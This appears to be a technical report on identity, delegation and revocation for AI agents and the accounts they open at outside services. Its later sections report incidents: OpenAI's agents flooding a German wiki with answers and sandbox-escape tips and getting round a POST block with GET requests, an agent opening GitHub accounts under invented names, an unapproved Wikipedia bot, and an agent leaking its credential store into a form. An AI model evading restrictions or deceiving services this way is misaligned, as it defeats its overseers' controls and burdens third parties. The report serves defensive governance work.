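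In what South calls recursive delegation, one agent splits up a task and passes parts of it, with some of its authority, to other agents, which may do the same. South wants the service at the end of the chain to verify every step back to the person who started it, and wants permissions to shrink at each step. South's October 2025 paper listed both among the problems existing standards had not solved. Researchers have since built and tested partial solutions.

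### Whose name the sub-agent uses

A sub-agent can use its parent's identity, have its own, or carry a token that names both itself and the party it acts for.

| The sub-agent | What the log shows | What an administrator can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Shares its parent's identity | Only the parent | The parent and all its sub-agents, together |
| Has its own identity | Only the sub-agent, unless another record names its parent | One sub-agent at a time; revoking the parent leaves the sub-agents working |
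| Carries a token naming both | The sub-agent and the party it acts for | One sub-agent, or all work for one person, if services check for revocation |

When agents share an identity, an administrator can cut them all off in an emergency with one revocation. But if one of ten sub-agents starts deleting orders, the administrator has to stop all ten. With separate identities, the administrator can stop just that sub-agent, but an investigator who looks up its identity six months later may find only a name like "worker-0412".

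Most companies should combine the last two options, because a sub-agent needs its own name before a token can include it. Sharing is acceptable for a batch of identical sub-agents that only read harmless data for a few seconds, since nobody would need to stop just one.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) goes further and says that an agent should be able to act only under a delegation from a user. This is awkward for an agent that runs automatically every night, but its sponsor could give it a standing delegation.

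### The "act" claim

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines how a program can exchange one token for another. The program sends the server a token for the party it represents and, optionally, a second token for the party that will do the work. If it sends only the first, the new token can only be used for impersonation. If it sends both, the server can issue a token that names both parties, but the standard doesn't require this.

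Suppose Priya, an accountant at the retailer, asks the accounting agent to find duplicate orders, and the agent starts a sub-agent called order-reader. When order-reader contacts the orders database, its token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "aud": "https://orders.example.com",
  "exp": 1790870400,
  "scope": "september-orders.read",
  "sub": "priya@example.com",
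  "act": {
    "sub": "order-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "accounting-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent before it. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent innermost. "exp" is the expiry, 16:00 UTC on 1 October 2026, in seconds since 1970. Priya's original token can include a "may_act" claim, which names who may act for her, so the server can refuse anyone else.

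This record is useful to an auditor but less useful for access control. Jones and colleagues require the database to base its decision only on the main claims and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as "informational only". If the company starts to suspect the accounting agent, the database can read that agent's name in order-reader's token but is not allowed to refuse the request because of it. Meeting South's requirement that the last service verify the whole chain therefore takes more than this record.

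The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the accounting agent's token leaves order-reader's token valid unless the company's software passes the revocation on.

Two drafts from April 2026 are meant to fill these gaps. IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the chain across several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the parties in different kinds of token. Neither is a standard, and the April versions were due to expire on 27 October and 1 November.

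### Permissions that can only shrink

A complete record of a chain does not limit anyone's permissions, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out. Order-reader's token could name everyone correctly and still give it everything Priya can do. The permissions should narrow like this:

| | Orders | Invoices | Refunds | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Read and change all | Read all | Approve up to $5,000 | When she changes jobs |
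| Accounting agent | Read all | Read all | None | 18:00 today |
| Order-reader | Read September's | None | None | 16:00 today |

Each row can include only permissions that the row above it also has. If order-reader requests October's orders, the database denies the request, even though Priya and the accounting agent are both allowed to read them. If an attacker hides an instruction in one of the orders telling order-reader to approve a refund, order-reader cannot approve it or start a helper that can.

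South describes two ways to enforce this. In the first, a central server issues each narrower token. The company then has one place to set policy and revoke access, but every new sub-agent has to wait for the server. In the second, the agent narrows the token itself, without contacting anyone, using a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits.

A Macaroon is a token secured by a chain of codes. The issuer computes the first code from the token's text and a secret key. To add a restriction such as "September only", the holder computes a new code from the restriction's text, using the current code as the key, and passes on the token with the new code in place of the old one. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way but cannot remove one, because that would require the earlier code, which nobody can compute from the new one. The service knows the secret key, so it can recompute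 the whole chain and detect any change.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) adds stricter checks to the same idea. Each agent signs the permissions it passes on. The system then works back from the last agent to the first, checking that each signature is valid, that each agent narrowed the permissions correctly, and that nothing has been revoked, without relying on earlier results. An agent can delegate to another only if a rule allows delegation between their types, up to a maximum depth. If the limit is two levels and each agent starts five others, the first agent can have 30 descendants, compared with 155 if a third level were allowed.

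These checks add little data or delay. In *AIP* (2026), another design of this kind, each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay in a trial with several agents. It also rejected all 600 attacks in the paper's tests. These results are good reasons to trust the format, but the format can't show whether the accounting agent chose the right permissions for order-reader.

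Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while an agent may attempt actions that nobody listed. They prefer to keep delegations in a central graph and check their conditions at every request, such as a condition that an agent may read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. Services must then consult the graph to decide whether to allow a request. For a sub-agent that lives two hours and does one thing, a fixed token is probably enough.

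### What SAGA does with copies

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, a system in which only people can register agents. A central service, the Provider, uses an outside identity service to confirm that each user is human. Users then register their agents and specify which other agents may contact them. To contact another agent, an agent gets a one-time key from the Provider, and the receiving agent uses that key to issue a token that expires after a set time or number of requests.

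If an agent copies itself, the copy cannot register its own identity. It has only its parent's keys, so it works under its parent's identity and limits. This prevents an agent and its copies from accumulating identities, but it has the drawbacks of any shared identity. A company that wants 155 separately named sub-agents would need a person to register each one.

Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attacker, including one with an expired token, one with a token stolen from another agent and one that tried to register copies of itself. The system stopped seven, but the eighth had a valid token and could misuse it until it expired. The test of copied agents depended on the human check, which the researchers assumed would work. An agent that can get past that check can register any agent.

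SAGA slowed ordinary work very little. Agents scheduled a meeting, prepared an expense report and wrote a blog post, using tokens good for ten requests. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to these tasks, which took between 28 seconds and six minutes. If contacting the Provider takes 0.1 seconds and the cryptography 0.007, an agent making 100 requests spends 10.7 seconds on this overhead with single-use tokens, and about a tenth of a second with one token good for all 100. But a thief who steals a 100-request token can also make up to 100 requests.

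*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider in SAGA as both the registry and the access-control engine. SAGA's guarantees therefore fail if the Provider stops following the rules.

### Sub-agents with several parents

Cascading revocation withdraws an agent's authority and everything that depends on it. This is simple when every agent has one parent, because the system can go from each agent to its children until none are left. It is harder when agents share helpers.

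Suppose the retailer's accounting agent and tax agent use the same translation agent. If the retailer withdraws the accounting agent's right to use it, a simple cascade shuts down the translation agent and interrupts the tax agent's work. A cascade that covers only the retailer's directory can also shut down too few agents, because it will miss any sub-agent that the translation agent has started at an outside firm.

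Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that a revocation should name a particular delegation and not an agent. They draw each delegation as an arrow from parent to child, starting from a few trusted roots. When someone withdraws arrow *e* from graph *G*, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which means all the agents that a path from a root could reach before and that no path can reach now. The translation agent keeps working because the path through the tax agent remains. Computing the list took about two thousandths of a second for 2,000 agents.

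The software must calculate the effect of simultaneous withdrawals jointly. If the company withdraws both arrows to the translation agent and the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds a surviving path both times and revokes nothing. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals on random graphs. An administrator shutting down a whole project could easily run into this problem.

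Liu and colleagues tested VERA with working software by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a common tool for building agents. VERA kept a shared agent working in all 320 withdrawals where the agent still had another parent, while a simple cascade cut it off every time. A cascade confined to one organisation failed in all 880 cases that crossed a boundary between organisations.

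These scores are less impressive than they look, because VERA's own rule defines the right answer. The finding that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with several parents is more informative, because it shows that the problem arises in quite ordinary designs. However, the researchers wrote those workflows themselves, so the figure is not an estimate for companies in general.

VERA's rule also assumes that any one parent is enough to authorise an agent. A company that requires two needs a different rule. If the translation agent itself has been leaking documents, the company should shut it down completely, however many parents it has.

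A shared agent that survives should stop using the authority the company withdrew. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would let it continue a job only after the system explicitly moves the job to another source of authority that is sufficient by itself. The translation agent could finish translating the tax agent's documents but would have to stop translating the accounting agent's, unless the tax agent was entitled to those too.

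### The delay before a revocation works

VERA determines which agents should lose access and leaves other systems to deliver that decision. A service that accepts tokens without checking with the issuer will accept a revoked one until it expires. In the worst case, the number of calls that still get through is the call rate multiplied by the sum of the token's remaining lifetime and the delivery delay. An agent that makes two calls a second with a ten-minute token and a five-second delay can make 1,210 more calls. A family of 155 such agents can make 187,550.

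With one-minute tokens, the family's total falls to 20,150. South suggests also limiting how many times each token can be used, because a fast agent can do a lot in a minute. If each of the 155 agents has a single token limited to 50 uses, together they can make at most 7,750 calls, however long revocation takes.

South describes revocation in chains like these as "largely unsolved". Revocation is hardest for tokens that agents narrow themselves, because the issuer may not know who holds the narrower versions. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework can notify services of a revocation almost immediately, but they may still not act on it.

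Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) show in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that a system can report a successful revocation while calls using the revoked authority still go through. They set up eight gateways, which are checkpoints between agents and their tools, and two receivers that each passed revocations to four of the gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver accepted the revocation, stored it and reported success, but its gateways never got it. In each of 60 rounds, 112 of 225 calls with revoked authority went through and changed a file or a database.

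The researchers had assigned 112 calls to those four gateways, so the share reflects their design and does not show how often revocations fail in practice. Worryingly, the sender had every reason to think the revocation had worked. In another test, a live agent could choose its next step after the revocation. With one path blocked, it got 344 calls through and made 145 changes. When the revocation reached all the gateways, they refused all 31 of its later calls.

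Liu and colleagues propose counting a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and an independent check of the files and databases finds no further changes during a set period. The retailer could do a simple version by trying order-reader's old token at each service and then checking the orders database for new activity.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a different approach, in which credentials stop working unless the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. If the proof is due every 30 seconds, stopping the parent cuts off its descendants soon afterwards, even if no revocation message reaches them. However, a parent that crashes also cuts off its healthy sub-agents. A misbehaving parent will keep sending proofs until it is stopped, so somebody still has to notice the problem.

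### Finding identities that nobody authorised

A company can trace a chain of agents only if it has records of that chain. When an agent has created an identity without authorisation, the registry has no entry for that identity, and the company has to find it some other way.

The fastest way to detect an unregistered account is an alert that goes off if the registry has no matching entry a minute after a system logs the account's creation. Adding a key to an existing account needs the same alert. The alert should go to a person, or at least to an agent from a different family than the one that created the account.

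Alerts miss events when a system's log is incomplete or isn't connected to the alerting system, so the company should also compare the registry with the accounts and keys that exist in each system. Any unregistered account or key needs an explanation. A registry entry with no matching account is usually harmless, though it may mean that someone deleted the account to hide it.

How often to compare depends on how long the identities last. A weekly comparison has a 1 in 168 chance of catching an account that exists for one hour, and a daily comparison has a 1 in 24 chance, so an identity that brief will usually appear only in the creation log. Comparisons mostly find forgotten identities.

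Neither method finds accounts at outside services. To find these accounts, the company can search its incoming mail for messages that services send to new users, such as "confirm your address" or "your trial ends on Friday". Searching only senders and subject lines finds most of these messages without anyone reading staff correspondence. The company can also search card statements and invoices for suppliers that nobody in purchasing recognises.

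Both searches would miss a free account registered with an outside email address. A mail search would not have found the Alex Morgan account, and card statements would have shown only its later subscription charges. The best remaining evidence is the agent's record of the pages it visited and the forms it submitted, if the company keeps one. AISI's first sign of trouble was unusual network traffic, so traffic logs are worth searching too.

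### The order of response

Suppose an alert shows that the accounting agent created an unregistered account called report-helper at 14:05. The company should respond in this order:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the agent's transcript, memory and working files, along with the relevant logs. The files may contain the only copy of a password to an outside account, and shutting down the agent may delete them. If the agent is moving money or data at that moment, pause it first and make the copies while it is paused.
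2. **Stop the agent that created the account.** Also tell the issuer to refuse requests from its whole family. If the company revoked report-helper first, a running accounting agent might simply create a replacement.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** This includes passwords, keys, current tokens and any long-lived tokens that can obtain new ones, for both report-helper and the accounting agent. Disable the accounts but don't delete them yet, since investigators may need the records.
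4. **Follow the descendants.** Search the logs for everything report-helper created or gave access to, then for everything those identities created, until a search finds nothing new. Repeat the search the next day, because a delayed job may have started something overnight.
5. **Tell the outsiders affected.** These may include the service where an agent opened an account, people it deceived and customers whose data it exposed. If personal data has leaked, the law may set a deadline, and European companies generally have 72 hours to notify the regulator. The company may therefore have to send this notice before it has finished the search.

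South warns that an identity may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems after its access is revoked, which leaves a way to regain access. Once the investigation is over, the company should remove the identity everywhere, including from the access lists of outside partners.

Zhu and Wang explain why it is a mistake to end the response after the second step, even though the agent is visibly no longer running. Suppose the agent has reserved goods with a supplier and put a message in a queue to complete the order later. The company confirms that the task is cancelled, the agent's token is revoked and its process has exited, but it doesn't check the queue. Another program then picks up the message and places the order.

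Cancelling a task is often only a request to stop it. Under the Model Context Protocol, for example, a confirmed cancellation does not prove that the underlying work has stopped. Zhou and Zhang add that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed its plan, and that an automatic retry can repeat an action whose outcome is unknown.

Zhu and Wang would have each service that could still carry out an action block anything that relies on the withdrawn authority. In a small simulation, an action that was already scheduled still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority centrally. It failed in both runs that also blocked it at the service. If an outside service offers no way to block or check pending work, they would record the result as "indeterminate". A company should do the same in its incident report, since "revoked" would suggest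 more certainty than the company has.

Revoking the agents' identities does not reverse what the agents have already done. If report-helper emailed 3,000 customer addresses to a stranger at 14:10, revoking its account at 14:20 does not retrieve them. The company can ask the recipient to delete the message but cannot check whether they kept a copy. It may be able to cancel an order or reverse a card payment, though usually not a payment in cryptocurrency. If other people have installed code that an agent published, removing the original doesn't remove their copies, so somebody has to contact those people.

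## Accounts at outside services

An outside service runs its own directory, so a company whose agent opens an account there can set only the permission ceilings that the service offers. To close the account, the company has to follow the service's procedure like any other customer.

The first person to register a team with an online service often becomes the team's administrator. NHIMG's *What breaks when an agent can sign itself up for third-party services?* lists this default among the hidden privileges that come with signing up, along with the right to invite others and recovery methods outside the company's control. Recovery is easy to overlook, but anyone who can read the mailbox given at registration can usually reset the password and take over the account. Signing up also means accepting terms and often entering a card, so an agent that signs up only to test one feature may leave its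 company with an administrator's account, a contract and a monthly bill.

### The protocol from Cloudflare and Stripe

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and sells domain names, and the payments company Stripe launched a protocol that lets AI agents skip the sign-up form. According to Cloudflare (2026), an agent can start without an account and finish with a working website on a newly bought domain. E2B, another participating provider, calls the protocol the Agentic Provisioning Protocol.

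Suppose a developer at the retailer wants a website for a Christmas sale. The developer installs Stripe's command-line tool, logs in to Stripe, and asks a coding agent to build the site and put it online.

In the first step, discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a machine-readable catalogue of what each provider sells, then picks something suitable. The developer doesn't need to know which providers exist.

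Authorisation follows when the agent requests something, such as a domain name from Cloudflare. Stripe vouches for the developer, who has already logged in, and Cloudflare checks whether the developer's email address belongs to an existing account. If it does, Cloudflare asks the developer for access to that account through an ordinary OAuth page. If it doesn't, Cloudflare opens a new account immediately. Cloudflare then sends a token to Stripe's tool, which stores it for the agent to use.

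Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token that Cloudflare can charge. The agent never sees the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

Cloudflare says a person must accept its terms of service. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that need a person: logging in to Stripe, accepting the terms, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code.

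The new account belongs to the developer, not the agent. Stripe describes the services as running "in accounts you own", and it attests only to the identity of the logged-in user. The account therefore has an owner and a working email address from the start, unlike most accounts that agents open themselves. But because the agent gets no identity of its own, the arrangement has the usual drawbacks of a shared identity.

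If the agent uses a Stripe login tied to the developer's personal email address, the retailer's shop runs on an account that the developer will keep after changing jobs.

Whether the agent created the account autonomously depends on what the developer had decided. A developer who installs the tool so that an agent can sign up for services has set a standing rule, though a broad one. A developer who followed a tutorial and asked for a website may never have thought about accounts.

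### Wrong domains and runaway bills

An agent can buy the wrong thing. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News reader who noticed that the prompt in Cloudflare's demonstration video asked for superseal.club, but the agent took superseal.cc. A domain bought by mistake is usually hard to return.

InfoQ also relays a developer's example of an agent that retries a faulty request all night and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill. The default cap would limit a single provider's charges to $100, but Stripe enforces it separately for each provider, so three providers could charge $300 in total. One of Stripe's starter templates for a subscription business lists eight providers. Some are probably alternatives to one another, but the total could still reach several hundred dollars. A company that wants to spend no more than $100 in all has to divide that amount among the providers' separate limits.

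Another Hacker News reader recalled that Fly.io, a hosting company, used to open accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-tracking service, and that customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io. Before the retailer depends on an account that Stripe set up, it should check that somebody can log in to the provider directly. Otherwise, if its relationship with Stripe ends, it will formally own an account that it cannot manage.

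Readers also worried about fraud, because scammers need a steady supply of new domains. Stripe's involvement ties each purchase to a Stripe customer with a payment method. This deters fraud only to the extent that stolen cards and fake Stripe accounts are hard to get.

### Changes since the launch

In May, InfoQ found nothing comparable at AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. Stripe's catalogue has grown quickly since then, reaching 49 providers by June, according to *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* by Banna, who leads the product, and passing 60 by late November. Banna also announced custom spending caps for each provider and separate credentials for development and live systems. Agents use the development credentials by default, so a confused agent is less likely to damage the live system.

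The command reference that Stripe published in July also includes an option, "--accept-tos", that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone. One example uses it to order a paid plan. Agents run the same commands as developers, so an agent could add the option itself unless something prevents it. If the option works for Cloudflare too, the original requirement that a person accept the terms now depends on how each developer configures the agent.

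Stripe asks for more care from other companies' platforms. It is testing a Provisioning API with selected companies. An app-building platform, for example, could use it to open accounts for its users. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* tells platforms to get new approval from an authorised user before every change, including each new connection to a provider. The platform should record who approved the change, the price, the terms and the spending limit. If the price or terms change before the order goes through, the user has to approve again. Coding agents must not call the API directly. Stripe may also require the account's owner to give a legal name and date of birth and confirm an email address.

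This resembles the procedure for issuing identities inside a company, with a person approving every request. But the platform must carry out most of these steps, and a platform that wants sign-ups to feel effortless has a reason to make the approval page easy to click through.

Closing down a service can leave resources and credentials behind. Through the API, removing a database asks the provider to delete it, while unlinking the database only stops Stripe from managing it. Unlinking the provider removes the connection from Stripe, but it deletes nothing at the provider and does not guarantee that the provider cancels the token. In the command-line tool, a provider stays authorised until somebody removes it, and removing a service leaves its old credentials in local files. A developer who unlinks everything in January may believe the Christmas shop is gone while its customer database is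 still online.

### An agent at an ordinary sign-up form

Most services are not in Stripe's catalogue, so an agent has to register with them as a person would. It enters an email address, opens the confirmation message, creates a password, ticks a box to accept the terms and perhaps enters a card number. The protocol keeps the card number away from the model and takes the user's identity from Stripe, but with an ordinary form the model handles all of this information itself and has to decide what to put in each field.

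Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe a test at Okta in which an agent got this badly wrong. They built a website for a fictional pie business, with an inquiry form asking for an email address and other routine details, and told an agent to fill it in. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, and used dolphin-mistral:7b, a model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions. The agent's instructions mentioned a tool for managing credentials, but nobody asked it to reveal any credentials.

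The agent entered its entire credential store in the email field as a comma-separated list, including email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens. A legitimate website would probably have rejected the entry as an invalid address, but the owner of a malicious one could have kept the credentials.

The result is weak evidence of how often agents do this. Kirk and Daly report one test without saying how many times they ran it, and Okta sells products for controlling agents' access. The model is also very small by current standards. Its mistake looks more like confusion than a willingness to break rules, so the missing safety restrictions may not have been the cause. In the two leaks that Kirk and Daly attribute to Anthropic's stronger Sonnet models, an attacker was using the chat channel that controlled the agent.

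Even so, the agent could leak the whole store only because it could read the whole store. An agent that registers for one service needs one email address and one new password, and should have no access to any others. Users of Stripe's tool need to be careful too, because it writes the credentials for all the services in an environment into one plain-text file, which a confused agent could copy into a form just as easily.

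### Rules for the organisation

An organisation that lets agents open outside accounts needs rules on which services they may use, which email address they give, who is responsible, how much they may spend and when the account closes. For the Christmas site, the rules might look like this:

| Rule | For the Christmas site | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Approved services | One named host and one named database provider | Customer data goes to a company that nobody has checked |
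| Company-controlled email | A mailbox on the retailer's own domain | Nobody can reset the password |
| Sponsor | The head of online sales | Nobody reads the provider's warnings |
| Budget | $60 a month for the host, $40 for the database | Each provider can charge up to the default cap |
| Closing date | 15 January | The site and its bills continue indefinitely |

The trial account that a company discovered a year later, in the earlier example, would have broken all five.

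The list of approved services should also specify what data each service may receive. A provider that is suitable for a test with invented orders may be unsuitable for real ones. NHI Mgmt Group likewise recommends replacing general internet access with lists of approved service types and domains, and with credentials that last for a single task. It accepts that some agents have to open vendor accounts as part of their job, but says each sign-up needs an owner, a time limit and a traceable purpose.

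The agent should not control the company mailbox. It needs only the confirmation link, which a person or a simple program can pass on. An agent that can read the mail for 40 accounts can reset all their passwords, and so can an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection.

Because the first user often becomes the administrator, the sponsor should register first and then invite the agent as an ordinary member. If that is too slow and the agent registers first, the sponsor should take over the administrator role as soon as the account exists. Some services offer no lesser role, at least in their free versions. The company then has to decide whether to trust the agent with everything in the account.

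On the closing date, someone should save any data the company needs, delete the rest at the provider, cancel the subscription, revoke the tokens and close the account. They should close the mailbox last, since the provider may send a final confirmation there. A spending cap cannot replace a closing date, and Stripe warns platforms not to assume that reaching a limit deletes anything.

### GitHub's terms for machines

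Services have their own rules about who may register. GitHub's terms, effective 27 April 2026, require a human to create each account and forbid registration by bots or other automated methods. They allow machine accounts, which perform only automated tasks, but a person must set up the account, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does.

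GitHub thus requires something much like a sponsor. But it does not require individuals to give their real names, so it may have only an email address for the responsible person.

A person or company may have one free account and one free machine account. Several people may direct the same machine account, so a company could run ten agents through it. If it wanted a separate account for each agent, it would presumably have to pay for the others.

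AISI's agent opened two accounts under invented names despite the terms, but the terms gave GitHub a reason to remove the accounts without first proving that the code was malicious. A company can also learn from the terms in advance that its agent may not register by itself.

GitLab, which offers a service similar to GitHub's, is in Stripe's catalogue, so an agent can set up GitLab services for a logged-in user. Both GitHub's and Stripe's approaches rely on a person who accepts responsibility. GitHub requires that person to create the account, while Stripe lets them log in once and leave the rest to the agent.

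### Identifiers for agents

A service that wants to admit some agents and refuse others needs to know which agent it is dealing with. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. They compare this to aviation, where the identifier for a particular Boeing 747 also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. They think identifiers are most useful when AI systems make payments or contact real people, and an agent that opens a paid account may well do both.

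*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, focuses more on the person behind the agent. It extends OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A service that checked all three would know whom to bill and which agent to block. In the Cloudflare protocol, Stripe supplies something like the user token, and the token that Cloudflare returns gives the agent access without identifying it.

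Neither proposal has become a standard that an ordinary website can rely on. Otsuka and colleagues describe a market of partial products. For example, Vouched extends bank-style customer checks to software agents, and HUMAN Security helps websites tell authorised agents from malicious bots. The products that issue and check agents' identities use incompatible credentials and trust different issuers, so one website may not recognise an identifier that another accepts. Few agents carry identifiers and few websites check them, so neither developers nor websites have much reason to adopt them. Stripe avoided this problem by starting with something providers already wanted, a customer with a payment method.

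Identifiers also help only with agents that present them, and an agent posing as a human won't present one. A service can offer better access to agents that identify themselves, but it still needs another check, such as a personhood credential, for everyone else.

### The wiki that closed open editing

Small websites often have no checks. Helmut Leitner runs DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, from Graz, Austria. The wiki had let anyone edit its pages for 25 years when OpenAI's agents began to write on it in May 2026.

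The agents were working on timed research tasks, and later groups received the same questions as earlier ones. They used DseWiki to pass on answers and tips for escaping their restricted test environment. Estimates of the number of posts on the wiki range from about 13,000 to 17,000, partly because researchers counted different sets of records. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, reports that the agents created about 4,600 pages, compared with the wiki's own 2,640. A moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, but on the busiest days removed only about 100 while some 400 new ones appeared.

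The agents also adapted to the deletions. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June and that the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

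The agents used more than 3,700 names, about half of which referred to OpenAI. Many of these names were probably not accounts in the sense used here, although Nolan calls them accounts. Editing required no password, and Cornelißen reproduces a request that sets a user name by changing a preference. A rule against opening accounts would therefore have missed much of this activity.

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions by writing to the wiki with GET requests. OpenAI allowed these requests, which normally only fetch a page, and blocked POST requests, which normally submit a form, but the wiki's old software accepted changes through either kind. A company that blocks POST requests may likewise fail to stop an agent from registering at an old or badly designed site. Allowing only approved sites is safer, though it also cuts the agent off from most of the web.

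Leitner had fewer options than OpenAI. SiliconANGLE reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud. Few people edit a wiki from a data centre, so blocking that cloud's addresses might have stopped the agents for a while without shutting out many human editors. But the operator of a nearly dormant website can't be expected to watch for such edits.

On 4 September, the day of the Reuters report, Leitner announced that editing would now require a password-protected login, which he would give out on request. This is the rule companies use for their own accounts, with Leitner as the approver. It did very little harm to DseWiki, because people had made only about 20 edits in the previous decade, but it would do much more harm to Wikipedia, where many useful corrections come from strangers who would not bother to ask for a login.

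Wikipedia instead requires approval for bots. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* describes an agent called TomWikiAssist, which Wikipedia blocked in March 2026 for operating without approval. The agent admitted on its blog that it had never applied, and wrote that it had been editing for weeks before the block, so the rule was enforced only after someone noticed the agent. In October 2026, WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* reported that Wikipedia's operator had found signs that OpenAI's agents were editing wiki entries and causing a sharp rise in traffic.

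### Who is bound when an agent accepts the terms

When an agent ticks an "I agree" box, the person or company using it may be bound by the contract. The agent itself cannot be a party to the contract because it has no legal personality.

In the US, the usual starting point for contracts made by software is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used to begin or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step, which describes an AI agent filling in a sign-up form quite well.

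The retailer therefore could not escape a contract just because none of its staff had read the terms. But section 14 does not bind a company to everything its agent agrees to. Under section 9 of the same Act, an electronic signature counts as a person's signature only if it was that person's act, which a court judges from the circumstances. The federal law on electronic signatures similarly requires that the electronic agent's action be legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

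If the developer asked for a website and the agent accepted a hosting company's standard terms, the retailer is very likely bound. This is less certain if a hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to buy something unrelated. The retailer could argue that it never authorised such a purchase. The provider could reply that the retailer chose to run the agent and gave it a card, while the provider had no way to know that anything was wrong. The provider's argument seems stronger the more ordinary the purchase looked.

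The 1999 Act was written mainly for programs that follow fixed instructions. Its official comments treat such a program as a tool and make its user responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw autonomous programs and expected courts to adapt the definition. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had set up a liability framework for autonomous agents, so courts will have to rely largely on general contract law.

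Terms that forbid automated registration can make it unclear whether a contract exists. A company whose agent registered at GitHub could argue that there is none, because GitHub offers accounts only to humans. This defence would be awkward, since without a contract the company had no right to use the account, and it could still be liable for any harm the agent caused there. A company can avoid most of these disputes by deciding in advance which terms its agents may accept and up to what price, and by referring everything else to a person.

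### Why a bank needs a person or a company

Banks have less freedom than other services to decide whom they accept. Under US rules that followed the Patriot Act of 2001, a bank must obtain an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and must verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. A company must give its name, a business address and usually a taxpayer number, and the bank generally has to identify the people who own or control it.

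The customer must be a person in the legal sense, which means a human being, a company or another legal entity. An AI agent is none of these, so it cannot be the customer, however good its cryptographic identifier is.

These rules are meant to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. They give investigators and courts a person to trace and punish, and they let the bank compare the customer's name with government lists. The bank also needs to know who is behind a company, because otherwise an agent's operator could register one, open an account in its name and stay hidden.

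A bank has to ask who the customer is before it opens an account, whereas a free online service can open the account first and look for the person responsible if something goes wrong. The bank's rules concern who the customer is, not who fills in the form, so a bank could accept an application that an agent had prepared for an identified customer.
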